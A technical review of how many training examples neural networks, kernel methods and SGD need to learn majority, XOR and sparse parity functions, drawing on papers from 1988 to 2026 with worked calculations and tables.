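Ahmad and Tesauro made two estimates of the number of random examples needed to learn majority perfectly. For the first, they extended the exponential curve until the expected number of wrong strings fell below one, which means an error of 1/2^n. This takes about 1,700 examples at n = 25, and the number grows as n². They considered this an overestimate, because in their runs 3n border strings were always enough for a network to make no mistakes on the test set. A much smaller random training set already contains 3n border strings, so their second estimate was that a number of examples proportional to n^1.5 should be enough.

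The arithmetic behind the second estimate is correct. At n = 25, 3n is 75, and 31 percent of random strings are border strings, so about 242 random examples will contain 75 of them. The share of border strings shrinks as 1.6/√n, so the number of examples needed grows as 1.9 times n^1.5. Without the factor of 1.9, the estimate at n = 25 would be only 125.

The resulting network is probably not perfect. On the exponential curve, the error at 242 examples is still about 4 percent, although a difference in input coding may explain part of this. The test sets were also small. Those for the 23-input networks contained 1,024 strings, and a network that made no mistakes on them could still be wrong on 0.3 percent of the 8.4 million possible strings, or about 24,500 (at 95 percent confidence).

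Training on 75 border strings also can't guarantee that a threshold unit computes majority, because the unit can fit the whole training set and still get a missing border string wrong. With three bits, for example, a unit with weights 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5 is wrong on 110 but right on the other seven strings. The same method works at any odd n, by slightly lowering the weights on the ones of the missing string and raising the threshold to match. To rule out every alternative at n = 25, a training set would have to contain all 10,400,600 border strings, which would take about 560 million random draws.

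A trained network can learn majority from far fewer examples if training makes its weights nearly equal. With the threshold in the middle, it computes majority correctly on every input if and only if its 13 smallest weights add up to more than its 12 largest. The n^1.5 estimate therefore depends on the inductive bias of gradient training, and the experiments support it for low error, not zero error.

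### Binary and real-valued inputs compared

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro tested whether the exponential curve was specific to majority. They compared majority with three other tasks. The real-valued threshold task is like majority, but its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 when they add up to more than n/2. In majority-XOR, the output is 1 when the last bit disagrees with the majority of the others. Threshold-XOR is the same, but with real values in place of all the bits except the last.

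Majority-XOR needs a hidden layer. With 26 bits, let q be the number of ones among the first 25 and b the last bit. One hidden unit turns on when q + 13b is at least 13, which happens when the majority of the first 25 bits is 1, the last bit is 1, or both. Another turns on when q + 13b is at least 26, which happens only when both are 1. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's gives the XOR of the majority and the last bit. In practice, Cohn and Tesauro needed three hidden units for reliable training.

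| | Majority | Real-valued threshold | Majority-XOR | Threshold-XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50 | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| Hidden units | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Training examples, in steps of 20 | 40 to 500 | 40 to 500 | 40 to 1,000 | 40 to 1,000 |
| Runs at each size | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Runs discarded | 3.8% | 7.7% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Better-fitting curve | exponential | 1/m | exponential | 1/m |
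| r² of that fit | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Each run started from new random weights and used new training strings. Training continued until the network fitted every example within a set margin, and Cohn and Tesauro discarded runs that hadn't done so after 50,000 passes over the data. They then measured the error on 2,048 new examples. The curves therefore describe only networks that fitted their training sets. This matters most for majority-XOR, where they discarded more than one run in eight.

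To compare the two laws, they plotted the logarithm of the error against m, which gives a straight line if the error falls exponentially, and 1/error against m, which gives a straight line if it follows a 1/m law. They measured how straight each line was with r², which is 1 for a perfect fit. They also created artificial data by adding noise to each fitted curve, in proportion to the error bars of the real data. If the real data fit a law worse than nearly all the artificial data made from its curve, that law probably didn't produce the real data.

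For majority, the exponential fitted the real data better than it fitted 40 percent of the artificial sets, but the corresponding figure for the 1/m law was only 6 percent. The 1/m law fitted better on the real-valued threshold task, at 40 percent against 14 percent for the exponential. It also fitted better on threshold-XOR, with an r² of 0.997 against 0.959.

The result for majority-XOR is weaker. The exponential fit better, with an r² of 0.994 against 0.940 for 1/m, but the artificial data did not settle the question, with figures of 40 percent for the exponential and 60 percent for 1/m. Cohn and Tesauro also noticed a small part of the curve that fell more slowly than an exponential. Both XOR tasks changed behavior at about 200 examples, and the fits cover only the larger training sets. No network in either task got every test example right.

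Cohn and Tesauro varied the learning rate, the momentum, the scale of the starting weights and the stopping rule, and found no significant effect on generalization over wide ranges. Changing how often the network updated its weights or using +1/−1 coding affected the constants of the curve but not its form. All four curves stayed below the theoretical bounds. One bound matched the real-valued tasks to within a small constant factor, but it applies to learners that make the best possible average prediction, and Cohn and Tesauro didn't know whether backpropagation does this.

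Binary inputs are easier partly because the weights can be imprecise without causing errors. In +1/−1 form, the sum of 25 bits is an odd number, so it is always at least 1 away from zero. Slightly unequal weights shift the sum by less than 1, so they change no answers. Real-valued inputs can add up to almost exactly the threshold, so even slightly unequal weights cause some errors. The table gives approximate errors for a unit with 25 inputs, a threshold in the middle and weights that vary at random around a common average.

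| Standard deviation of the weights, relative to their average | Error on bit strings | Error on real-valued inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 5% | about 0.001% | 1.6% |

Halving the spread of the weights halves the error on real-valued inputs but reduces the error on bit strings by much more. This explains why the two kinds of task differ, but it isn't enough to derive the exponential fall in error, which also depends on how quickly training evens out the weights.

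### A gap in the spectrum of networks

Physicists had proposed a different explanation in *Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990). In their model, a network's weights are drawn at random many times, and the distribution of the resulting networks' errors ε is called the spectrum. Training discards every network that gets an example wrong, then picks one of the remaining networks at random. A network with error ε gets all m random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. The paper showed that the learning curve in this model depends only on the spectrum, which is fixed before training starts.

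The part of the spectrum near zero error determines the shape of the curve. If the density of networks with error ε is proportional to ε^(c−1), the average error after m examples is c/(m + c + 1), which falls as 1/m for large m. If instead some networks are perfect and all the others have an error of at least ε0, the spectrum has a gap between 0 and ε0. The fraction of imperfect networks that fit all m examples then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ε0)^m, so the average error falls exponentially.

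If every weight must be +1 or −1, there is a large gap in error between a network that computes majority perfectly and the best imperfect ones. At n = 25, the best imperfect networks include those with one weight of the wrong sign. Such a network errs only when the other 24 bits split evenly, which happens for 16 percent of strings, so any network with a lower error must be perfect. There are 2^25 possible networks, and the chance that any imperfect one classifies all m random examples correctly is at most 2^25 × 0.839^m. After 125 examples, this is below 1 percent.

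Fewer examples are enough in practice. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), when strings are very long, the correct network is typically the only one that fits the examples once there are more than about 1.245 per input. At n = 25, that would be about 31 examples. Known algorithms can have trouble finding the correct network when there are between 1 and 1.5 examples per input.

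Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found the same contrast between continuous and discrete weights. When the weights vary continuously and the training error depends on them smoothly, the generalization error eventually falls as 1/m. With discrete weights, it can drop abruptly to zero. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, developed two approximate versions of the theory and proposed a classification of the shapes learning curves can take when the network can represent the rule. They also found that the approximations generally predict the wrong shape when the network can't represent the rule.

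A recent experiment with another training method is consistent with an abrupt drop in error. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, generated data from a five-layer circuit with 32 input bits and 32 output bits, in which each node copies a bit or takes the majority of three. Their method searches for weights that satisfy a set of constraints, and usually finds networks equivalent to ones whose nonzero weights are all +1 or −1. Its accuracy on new strings stayed well below 100 percent with 128 examples, but appeared to be approaching 100 percent with 256 or more. MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no such change. The evidence for a threshold near 256 is thin because it comes from only four training-set sizes. Elser and Lal also describe their gradient-trained networks as a baseline that others could improve.

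The networks in the 1988 and 1990 experiments had continuous weights, so this account of the gap does not apply to them directly. Cohn and Tesauro's preliminary findings suggested that majority had no gap, except perhaps an "inductive gap", in which training for some reason avoids the nearly perfect networks. The construction with a missing border string supports their doubt that a gap exists. It gives a network that is wrong on a single string, so at n = 50 any gap can be no wider than 1/2^50. A longer paper, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), confirmed the exponential curves and reported no evidence of the predicted gap.

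### Finite and continuous families of functions

Later theory traced the difference to whether the learner chooses from a finite or a continuous family of functions. In *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, Schuurmans (1997) proved that any learner that fits all its examples has an exponential learning curve if the family is finite, and that no learner can beat the 1/m rate on every target and input distribution if the family is continuous. There are finitely many functions on bit strings of a fixed length but a continuum of functions on real-valued inputs, so the result matches the pattern in Cohn and Tesauro's experiments. Bousquet and colleagues later showed that the best achievable rate for any family of at least three functions is always exponential, 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

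The proof for finite families still uses a gap. A finite set of functions has a smallest error above zero, which serves as ε0. For majority on 50 bits, this error is 1/2^50. Threshold units can compute up to about 2^2500 functions of 50 bits, so the bound is uninformative until m reaches about 2 × 10^18. The theorem guarantees that the curve eventually becomes exponential, but it does not explain why Cohn and Tesauro already saw an exponential with 40 to 500 examples.

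An exponential curve isn't evidence of generalization either. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that masters each situation separately on meeting it, like the lookup table in the previous section. If K situations are equally common, the error after m examples is about e^(−m/K), so it falls by a factor of e every K examples. For 25-bit strings, K is 33.5 million. The error Ahmad and Tesauro measured fell by the same factor every 100 examples, and this much faster rate is the evidence of generalization.

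Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and that one can't tell from the curve alone how the learner works inside. Cohn and Tesauro's 1990 experiments partly support this, since changing the inputs changed the curve while the networks and training stayed the same. But they drew the inputs uniformly in both cases, so a difference in how often situations occur cannot explain the change. Power-law and exponential curves are both common elsewhere, and the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) discusses evidence for each.

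### Recent results for transformers

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of various sizes on the majority of 100 bits, with 10,000 examples each. All of them scored perfectly on test sets of 1,000 strings. With 100 examples per input bit, this is an easy test by the standards of the 1988 curve, where 7 per bit already gave a low error. The result shows that transformers can learn majority, but not how many examples they need.

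Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic via Gradient Descent*, reach the opposite conclusion by theory alone. In their problem, the label is the majority of only k of the n bits, with k proportional to n, and the learner isn't told which k. They state that after a polynomial number of steps with slightly inaccurate gradients, the mean squared error on +1/−1 labels can remain close to 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0. The theorem is meant to cover any differentiable model.

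A short calculation contradicts it. Suppose that half the bits vote. For long strings, the majority of all the bits agrees with the majority of the voters about 75 percent of the time. Without any training, a model that outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to the majority of all the bits therefore has a squared error of 0.25 on three quarters of the strings and 2.25 on the rest, which averages to 0.75. Training can improve on this because only the voting bits are correlated with the label.

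## XOR: from four points to two relevant bits among many

Neither of the two relevant bits in XOR is correlated with the output, whereas in majority every bit is weakly correlated with it. Researchers have used XOR in two forms. The older form has two input bits, so there are only four possible inputs. In the newer form, the learner has to find the two relevant bits among n input bits.

Only the n-bit version tests generalization. With four strings, the training set is the whole truth table, so a successful run shows only that training can find a solution. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained a network with nine parameters on the four strings and noted in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* that they could not test it on data outside the training set.

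### How often training fails on four strings

*Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* (Tesauro and Janssens, 1988) is mainly about how training time grows with the number of bits, but it also reports how often training fails on XOR. Tesauro and Janssens used a network with four hidden units, although two are enough, because they expected spare units to reduce failures. They trained it on the four strings in order, changing the weights after each one, until every output was within 0.1 of the correct value. They varied the learning rate and the momentum, which is the share of each weight change that carries over into the next, and did 10,000 runs at each setting.

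Between 0.8 and 17 percent of the runs failed, depending on the setting. At the settings with the shortest average training time, about 95 presentations (24 passes over the four strings), 2 to 5 percent failed. Higher learning rates made successful runs faster but caused more failures. With a momentum of 0.94, raising the learning rate increased the failure rate from 1.1 to 12.9 percent. The average training time fell from 108 to 95 presentations, then rose to 106 as failures increased, because the average counts a failed run as having a speed of zero.

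With 10,000 runs, a failure rate of 2 percent has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Smaller studies are much less precise. When the Sutro Group re-ran the XOR experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues, 5 of 30 networks with two hidden units failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of 6 to 35 percent. Failures were much rarer in the original runs. The group attributes the difference to the original experimenters nudging the weights of stalled runs and continuing training, which the group did not do.

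### Local minima, saddle points and plateaus

Tesauro and Janssens described their failed runs as stuck in local minima, but they recorded only that a run had not finished by a cutoff time. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the error. At a saddle point the slope is also zero, but the error falls in some directions and rises in others, so a saddle point can delay training for a long time without stopping it permanently.

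*Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) describes a disagreement among researchers about which of the two occurs in XOR networks. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, by Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), reports that early proofs showed that one version of the smallest XOR network has no poor local minima, while later work found some in larger networks and in networks with effectively infinite weights. These studies measured error in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable. Mehta and colleagues ran their own search with a very small penalty on large weights. With two hidden units, some minima misclassified the strings. With three to six, every minimum they found fitted all four strings, except the trivial one in which all weights are zero. This supports the 1988 decision to use spare hidden units.

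A cutoff at 50,000 rounds of training would have wrongly counted one run recorded by Yang and colleagues as stuck. They started all the weights between 0 and 0.1. For about 70,000 rounds, the two hidden units responded almost identically and the mean squared error stayed near 0.25, which is what a network gets by answering 0.5 to every string. The units' responses then separated, and by about 80,000 rounds the network had the right answers.

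### Six solutions to the same problem

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units on the four strings. Only 296 reached the strict target for training error. They treated two networks as the same if swapping the hidden units or rescaling their weights turned one into the other, and then grouped the networks by similarity, which gave six clusters.

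The two largest clusters, with 88 and 83 networks, rely on the absolute values |x1 + x2| and |x1 − x2|. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|. When the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, |x1 + x2| is 2 if the bits match and 0 if they differ, while |x1 − x2| is 0 if they match and 2 if they differ. In the other four clusters, with 25 to 34 networks each, both hidden units respond to the same sum or difference but turn on at different thresholds.

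The networks in the two largest clusters give the same outputs on all four strings but different outputs at the center of the square, where both inputs are 0. A network based on |x1 − x2| gives this point the same output as a pair of matching bits, while one based on |x1 + x2| gives it the same output as a pair of different bits. Neither output is wrong, since no bit string lies there. The four strings give no reason to prefer either kind of network, because flipping one input bit and the output leaves XOR unchanged and turns each kind into the other. Mehta and colleagues nevertheless proposed that a stable network should output 0 whenever its two inputs are close, which would favor |x1 − x2|.

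### Why a small random start lies near a saddle point

Now suppose the string has n bits and the label is x1·x2, the XOR of the first two bits in +1/−1 form. At n = 1,000, there are 499,500 possible pairs of bits.

As with any parity, knowing only one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, and this affects the first steps of training. Take a hidden ReLU unit with weights w1 to wn and output weight a. While the network's output is close to zero, gradient descent changes w1 in proportion to a times the average of label × x1, counting only strings that turn the unit on. Since x1·x1 = 1, label × x1 is just x2. The unit turns on slightly more often when x2 has the same sign as w2, so the average is small and proportional to w2:

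- the change in w1 is proportional to a·w2;
- the change in w2 is proportional to a·w1.

If both weights are zero, neither changes. If a is positive, the sum w1 + w2 grows and the difference w1 − w2 shrinks, and if a is negative, the reverse happens. The point where all weights are zero is therefore a saddle point, and training from small random weights starts close to it.

The initial push is also weak. At n = 1,000, a typical weight is about 3.2 percent of the length of the unit's weight vector, and the average above is about 0.013. In a batch of B strings, the random error in this average is about √(1/(2B)). The error is as large as the average when B is πn, or about 3,100 strings. A gradient step can therefore pick out the relevant bits reliably only if the batch size is at least of order n.

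### Why kernel methods need about n² examples

A kernel method compares a new string x with each of the m training strings using a fixed similarity function K, and outputs

α1·K(x, x1) + α2·K(x, x2) + … + αm·K(x, xm),

where x1 to xm here stand for whole training strings. Training chooses only the α's. A very wide network whose hidden weights barely move during training behaves in almost the same way, and theorists call its similarity function the neural tangent kernel.

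Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that such methods need many examples to learn parities:

1. Once the training strings are fixed, every possible output is a combination of m fixed functions. One can replace these with at most m uncorrelated functions, scaled so that each has an average square of 1.
2. The share of a parity that these functions can reproduce is the sum of its squared correlations with them.
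3. The parities of different pairs are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of any one function with all of them therefore add up to at most 1.
4. The m functions together have a total of at most m to spread over n(n − 1)/2 parities. The mean squared error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore at least 1 − m/(n(n − 1)/2). Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

A kernel method thus needs at least (1 − ε)·n(n − 1)/2 examples to guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every pair. For parities of k bits, the number of k-bit subsets replaces the number of pairs. No fixed kernel with fewer dimensions than this can fit all the sparse parities. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this is because some parity will always lie far from every combination of the fixed features.

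Hsu points out that the bound holds even if the experimenter chooses the training strings, as long as they do so before seeing the labels. Suppose n = 1,000 and the experimenter picks the string of all zeros and the 1,000 strings with a single 1. Only two of the single-1 strings have label 1, and the positions of their 1s are the relevant bits. A kernel method trained on the same 1,001 strings still has an average squared error of at least 0.998.

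The bound applies to learners that must handle every pair of bits. A kernel that gives extra weight to bits 1 and 2 can learn their XOR easily, which is another reason to draw the relevant bits at random. The bound is also on squared error, which can be large even when every classification is correct, because outputs can have the right sign but be mostly tiny.

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that, under a classification loss, any fixed set of features fails on some k-bit parity unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k. The theorem assumes that k is odd, so it doesn't cover XOR (k = 2), and at k = 3 it rules out little. The paper also proves that gradient descent can train a two-layer network on these parities, but with inputs designed to make the relevant bits correlate with the label. *Approximate is Good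 Enough* (2020) proves related limits that also apply to features drawn at random.

### How SGD learns XOR from about n examples

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that ordinary minibatch SGD needs only about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn the XOR of two bits among n. Earlier proofs for SGD needed about n² examples and at least n² hidden units, according to a comparison in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024). Other earlier proofs reached order n but assumed n^n hidden units or infinitely many.

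The theorem holds for large enough n under these conditions, where C is a constant that Glasgow does not specify:

| Setting | Condition |
|---|---|
| Network | one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases |
| Width | between (log n)^C and n^C hidden units |
| Batch size | at least n·(log n)^C new strings at every step |
| Loss | logistic, proportional to log(1 + e^(−label × output)) |
| Step size | between 1/n^C and 1/(log n)^C |
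| Trained weights | both layers at once, from small random values |

In the first phase, the network finds the relevant bits. Its output is close to zero, so the logistic loss is nearly a straight line and each hidden unit develops almost independently of the others. Units with a positive output weight increase the size of w1 + w2, and those with a negative one increase the size of w1 − w2. (Glasgow's labels have the opposite sign, which swaps these two cases.) The growth is exponential, at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At n = 1,000, the useful part of a unit's weights has to grow about 32-fold to match the rest, which takes 8.7 units of time, or 870 steps of size 0.01. This estimate is rough because the rate changes as the useful part approaches the size of the rest.

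The proof is difficult mainly because the units affect each other slightly, and a general bound on this effect is larger than the weak initial push. Glasgow solves this by pairing each string with the one in which both relevant bits are flipped. The two strings have the same label, and their contributions to the change in w1 and w2 nearly cancel unless the flip turns the hidden unit on or off. The interference on these two weights is therefore small enough for many units to keep growing in the right direction.

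By the end of this phase, at least 10 percent of the hidden units respond strongly to each of the four combinations of the relevant bits. A narrow network could miss one of the combinations. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyses similar data and estimates that r hidden units cover all four with probability at least 1 − 4·(3/4)^r, because each unit has about a one-in-four chance of moving toward any given combination. That gives at least 60 percent for 8 units and 96 percent for 16.

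In the second phase, the network balances these features. Its output now depends almost entirely on the two relevant bits, so the problem is in effect the four-string one again. For each of the four combinations of these bits, the margin is the label times the output, which is positive when the answer is right. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the output is largest where the margin is smallest. It is 5.7 times as large at a margin of 1 as at a margin of 3. The combination with the smallest margin therefore catches up, and training continues until all four margins are large.

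Glasgow's proof relies on training both layers at once. A unit's hidden weights and output weight each grow faster as the other gets larger, so units that have learned the relevant bits outgrow the rest. With fixed output weights, the argument could not rule out that the other units still substantially affect the output.

The theorem assumes new strings at every step, so it does not cover repeated passes over a fixed training set. Glasgow leaves batches of a single string as an open question. The result is close to the best possible for learners that treat all directions in the input space alike, as SGD does when the starting weights have no preferred direction. Glasgow proves that any such learner has an average error of at least 3 percent with n/(log n)² examples or fewer.

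### Sign SGD

Kou and colleagues prove that sign SGD also learns XOR from on the order of n examples. Sign SGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so all weights move by equal amounts, but their version leaves a weight unchanged if the size of its gradient is below a threshold. It also shrinks all weights a little at each step. For XOR, the hidden units square their weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. The output weights are fixed, and the hidden weights start at +1 or −1. Parities of k bits need on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

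For a squaring unit, the average gradient at the start has size 2 for each relevant weight and is exactly 0 for every other weight. In a batch of B strings, each gradient also has a random error of about 2√(n/B). A threshold of 1 excludes the irrelevant weights if all their errors are smaller than 1. At n = 1,000, the largest of these errors is usually less than 3.7 times the typical one, so a batch of about 8n·ln n, or 55,000 strings, is enough. The factor of ln n appears because all 998 errors must be below the threshold at once.

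### The comparison at n = 1,000

If one ignores constants and logarithms, the trained networks need a thousandth as many examples as a kernel method:

| Learner | Order of examples | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD on a two-layer ReLU network (Glasgow) | n | 1,000 |
| Sign SGD (Kou and colleagues) | n | 1,000 |
| Kernel method | n² | 1,000,000 |

For kernel methods, Hsu's bound gives an exact minimum of 449,550 examples for a mean squared error of 0.1 at n = 1,000. There is no comparable figure for SGD. Multiplying Glasgow's smallest batch size by the largest number of steps, at the largest step size, gives C·n·(log n)^(2C+1) examples. At n = 1,000, that is 330,000 if C is 1 and 31 million if C is 2. With C = 2, the total would fall below n²/2 only once n reached about 3 million. Sign SGD also needs a new batch at every step, so seven steps with 55,000 strings each would use 385,000 strings,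 not far below the kernel minimum.

The theorems also require a minimum n that grows as the desired error ε shrinks. Kou and colleagues report that Glasgow's result needs n to be at least e^((1/ε)^C). Even with C = 1, an error of 10 percent would require n to be at least 22,000. Their own condition is much milder, requiring only that n exceed a multiple of the squared logarithm of the width divided by ε. These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but real networks may need far fewer examples, so the thousandfold gap at n = 1,000 only illustrates the growth rates.

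Logarithmic factors can also make a directly measured growth rate misleading. Doubling n doubles the number of examples needed if that number is proportional to n, and quadruples it if the number is proportional to n². If the number were instead proportional to n·(log n)^5, going from 1,000 to 2,000 bits would multiply it by 3.2, which someone running a small experiment could easily mistake for quadratic growth.

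### Testing for feature learning with a frozen hidden layer

The difference in growth rates comes from feature learning. A kernel method must spread its fixed features over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, while a trained network can turn its hidden units toward the one relevant pair. A low error doesn't prove that a particular network has learned features, but an experimenter can check by training a second network from the same starting weights on the same data, updating only the output weights.

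Hsu's argument applies to this frozen network too, with the number of hidden units in place of the number of examples. At n = 1,000, a network with 1,000 frozen random units has an average squared error of at least 0.998, however many examples it is trained on. If the starting weights treat all bits alike, the expected error is the same for every pair, so the experimenter cannot have picked an unusually hard pair. If the fully trained network succeeds where the frozen one fails, the changes in its hidden units explain the difference. The comparison is less informative for short strings. At n = 20 there are only 190 pairs, so the bound doesn't rule out 1,000 frozen units fitting all of them.

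## Parity of a few hidden bits: examples, steps and hidden progress

XOR, which has two relevant bits, is the easiest case of sparse parity. At the start of training, the gradient weakly pushes a hidden unit toward the right pair, and SGD can learn the rule from about n examples, where n is the number of input bits. Each additional relevant bit weakens that push, so the computation needed for training rises steeply with k, the number of relevant bits, even though the data still contain more than enough information to determine the rule.

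### Why a nearly right guess earns no credit

Suppose the label is x1·x2·x3, where each bit is +1 or −1, and a learner guesses x1·x2·x4, which has two of the three bits right. Multiplying the guess by the label gives x3·x4, because x1 and x2 each appear twice and cancel. This product is +1 on half of the strings and −1 on the other half, so the guess is right 50 percent of the time, the same as a guess with none of the right bits.

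The same cancellation happens for any two different parities, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them, which averages 0. A learner that guesses subsets and measures their accuracy therefore gets no feedback until it finds the exact subset. Partly correct guesses are much more useful for majority, since a threshold unit with most of its weights right already does better than chance.

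### The statistical query bound

The statistical query (SQ) model turns this into a lower bound. An SQ learner chooses a function of the string and the label, with values between −1 and +1, and receives the average of that function over all strings, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples, which a finite batch only approximates.

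The bound follows in four steps:

1. One can write any query as a(x) + label·b(x). The average of a(x) is the same for every hidden parity, so only the correlation between b and the parity carries information.
2. As in Hsu's argument about kernels, the squares of b's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with b larger than τ.
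3. For every other parity, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable answer. If the learner always receives that answer, each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.
4. Finding the right one of the k-bit subsets therefore takes about τ² times the number of subsets, which is of order n^k when τ and k are fixed.

With n = 30, k = 4 and τ = 0.1, there are 27,405 subsets, and each query rules out at most 100 of them, so the learner needs about 274 queries. Fifteen labelled examples could in principle be enough according to the counting limit. Doubling n to 60 multiplies the number of queries by almost 18 but raises the counting limit only from 15 to 19, because that limit grows as k log n.

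The bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which combines individual examples exactly. SGD with small batches also uses individual examples, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it either. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) describes it as still an open question whether such training can do better than the SQ model predicts.

### Is noisy parity still hard in 2026?

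The SQ bound is a theorem, but it covers only learners that work from averages. Theorists argue that other methods would also be slow by assuming that parity is hard to learn when some labels are wrong, a problem known as learning parity with noise (LPN). Barak and colleagues trace the version of this assumption for a few hidden bits to a 2003 conjecture by Michael Alekhnovich. Under this assumption, the computing time must grow as n^(ck) for some constant c, even if the share of wrong labels is very small.

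Cryptographers more often use the version in which the hidden subset can be any size. *Spectral Method attacks Sparse LWE, Sparse LPN and Beyond* (2026) lists it among the central hardness assumptions of modern cryptography, along with a close relative called learning with errors (LWE). LWE usually works modulo a number larger than 2. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely expect LPN to be hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong, but that a small hidden subset makes the problem more tractable. For fixed k, trying every subset takes on the order of n^k attempts, which is polynomial in n, so "hard" in this case means only that the exponent has to grow with k.

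Researchers were still relying on LPN in the second half of 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) bases a hardness proof on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the hidden subset. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026, revised September), Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues call the assumption foundational. They also note that theorists have proved typical instances of LWE are hard if the worst instances of certain other problems are, but that whether the same can be proved for LPN remains a central open question.

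Newer results have challenged several related assumptions. In November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed new results from Anthropic. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack on some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure, but no improved attack on mainstream systems without that structure. It also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Neither result settles the status of LPN. The quantum attack exploits structure that LPN lacks, and an algorithm slightly faster than exponential is still far from polynomial. CIRG doesn't discuss parity, so the latest direct evidence that researchers trust the LPN assumption dates from September.

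### Long plateaus and sudden drops in error

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the n^k limit. They trained MLPs with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with a zigzag or sine-wave response, each of which can compute parity by itself, and networks that multiply k weighted sums. The main runs covered 15 network designs, three kinds of random starting weights and three measures of error. Every combination of these, at every batch size, met the criterion given earlier, that a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate succeed.

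Transformers and MLPs with only k hidden units were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 strings, which is still a small batch size. Extra hidden units therefore make training easier but are not essential.

In almost all designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for most of the run and then fell quickly to zero. But in MLPs whose 100 or 1,000 hidden units raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, so learning parity does not always involve a plateau.

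On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n whose exponent increased with k, as the SQ bound would suggest. The exponent rose at larger n, so the small runs don't show that SGD matches the bound in general.

### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that SGD moves at random until it hits the right subset, which could have explained why the error curve stays flat and then suddenly drops.

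Random search has the same chance of success at every attempt, so about 29 percent of searches would finish in less than half the median time, and some would finish almost at once. There were no such early successes in a million training runs. Runs that started from identical weights but trained on different strings took similar times, while runs with different starting weights took very different times. If training time were determined mainly by luck during training, the choice of strings should have mattered more.

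The effect of network width was also evidence against random search. If training were a random search, a network with ten times as many hidden units would in effect run ten times as many searches at once and should finish about ten times sooner. On the parity of 3 bits out of 40, widening the network shortened training at first, but the training time then levelled off.

Barak and colleagues found more direct evidence in the weights. They tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually while the error was still flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels. They call this hidden progress. During the plateau, accuracy alone cannot distinguish a network that is about to succeed from one that is learning nothing.

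### The Fourier gap for n = 5 and k = 2

A calculation with five bits shows where the hidden progress comes from. Let the label be x1·x2, and take one ReLU hidden unit whose five weights all start at 1. The unit turns on when the bits add up to more than zero, which means that most of them are +1. This happens for 16 of the 32 strings.

Barak and colleagues use minus the label times the output as the measure of error. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the average of label × input, counting strings on which the unit is off as 0:

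| Weight | Label × input | Strings with +1 | Strings with −1 | Average over all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | x2 | 11 | 5 | 3/16 |
| w2 | x1 | 11 | 5 | 3/16 |
| w3 | x1·x2·x3 | 7 | 9 | −1/16 |
| w4 | x1·x2·x4 | 7 | 9 | −1/16 |
| w5 | x1·x2·x5 | 7 | 9 | −1/16 |

These averages are half the Fourier coefficients of majority, because the unit's state (1 for on, 0 for off) equals (1 + majority)/2. For five bits, majority has a coefficient of 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each set of three.

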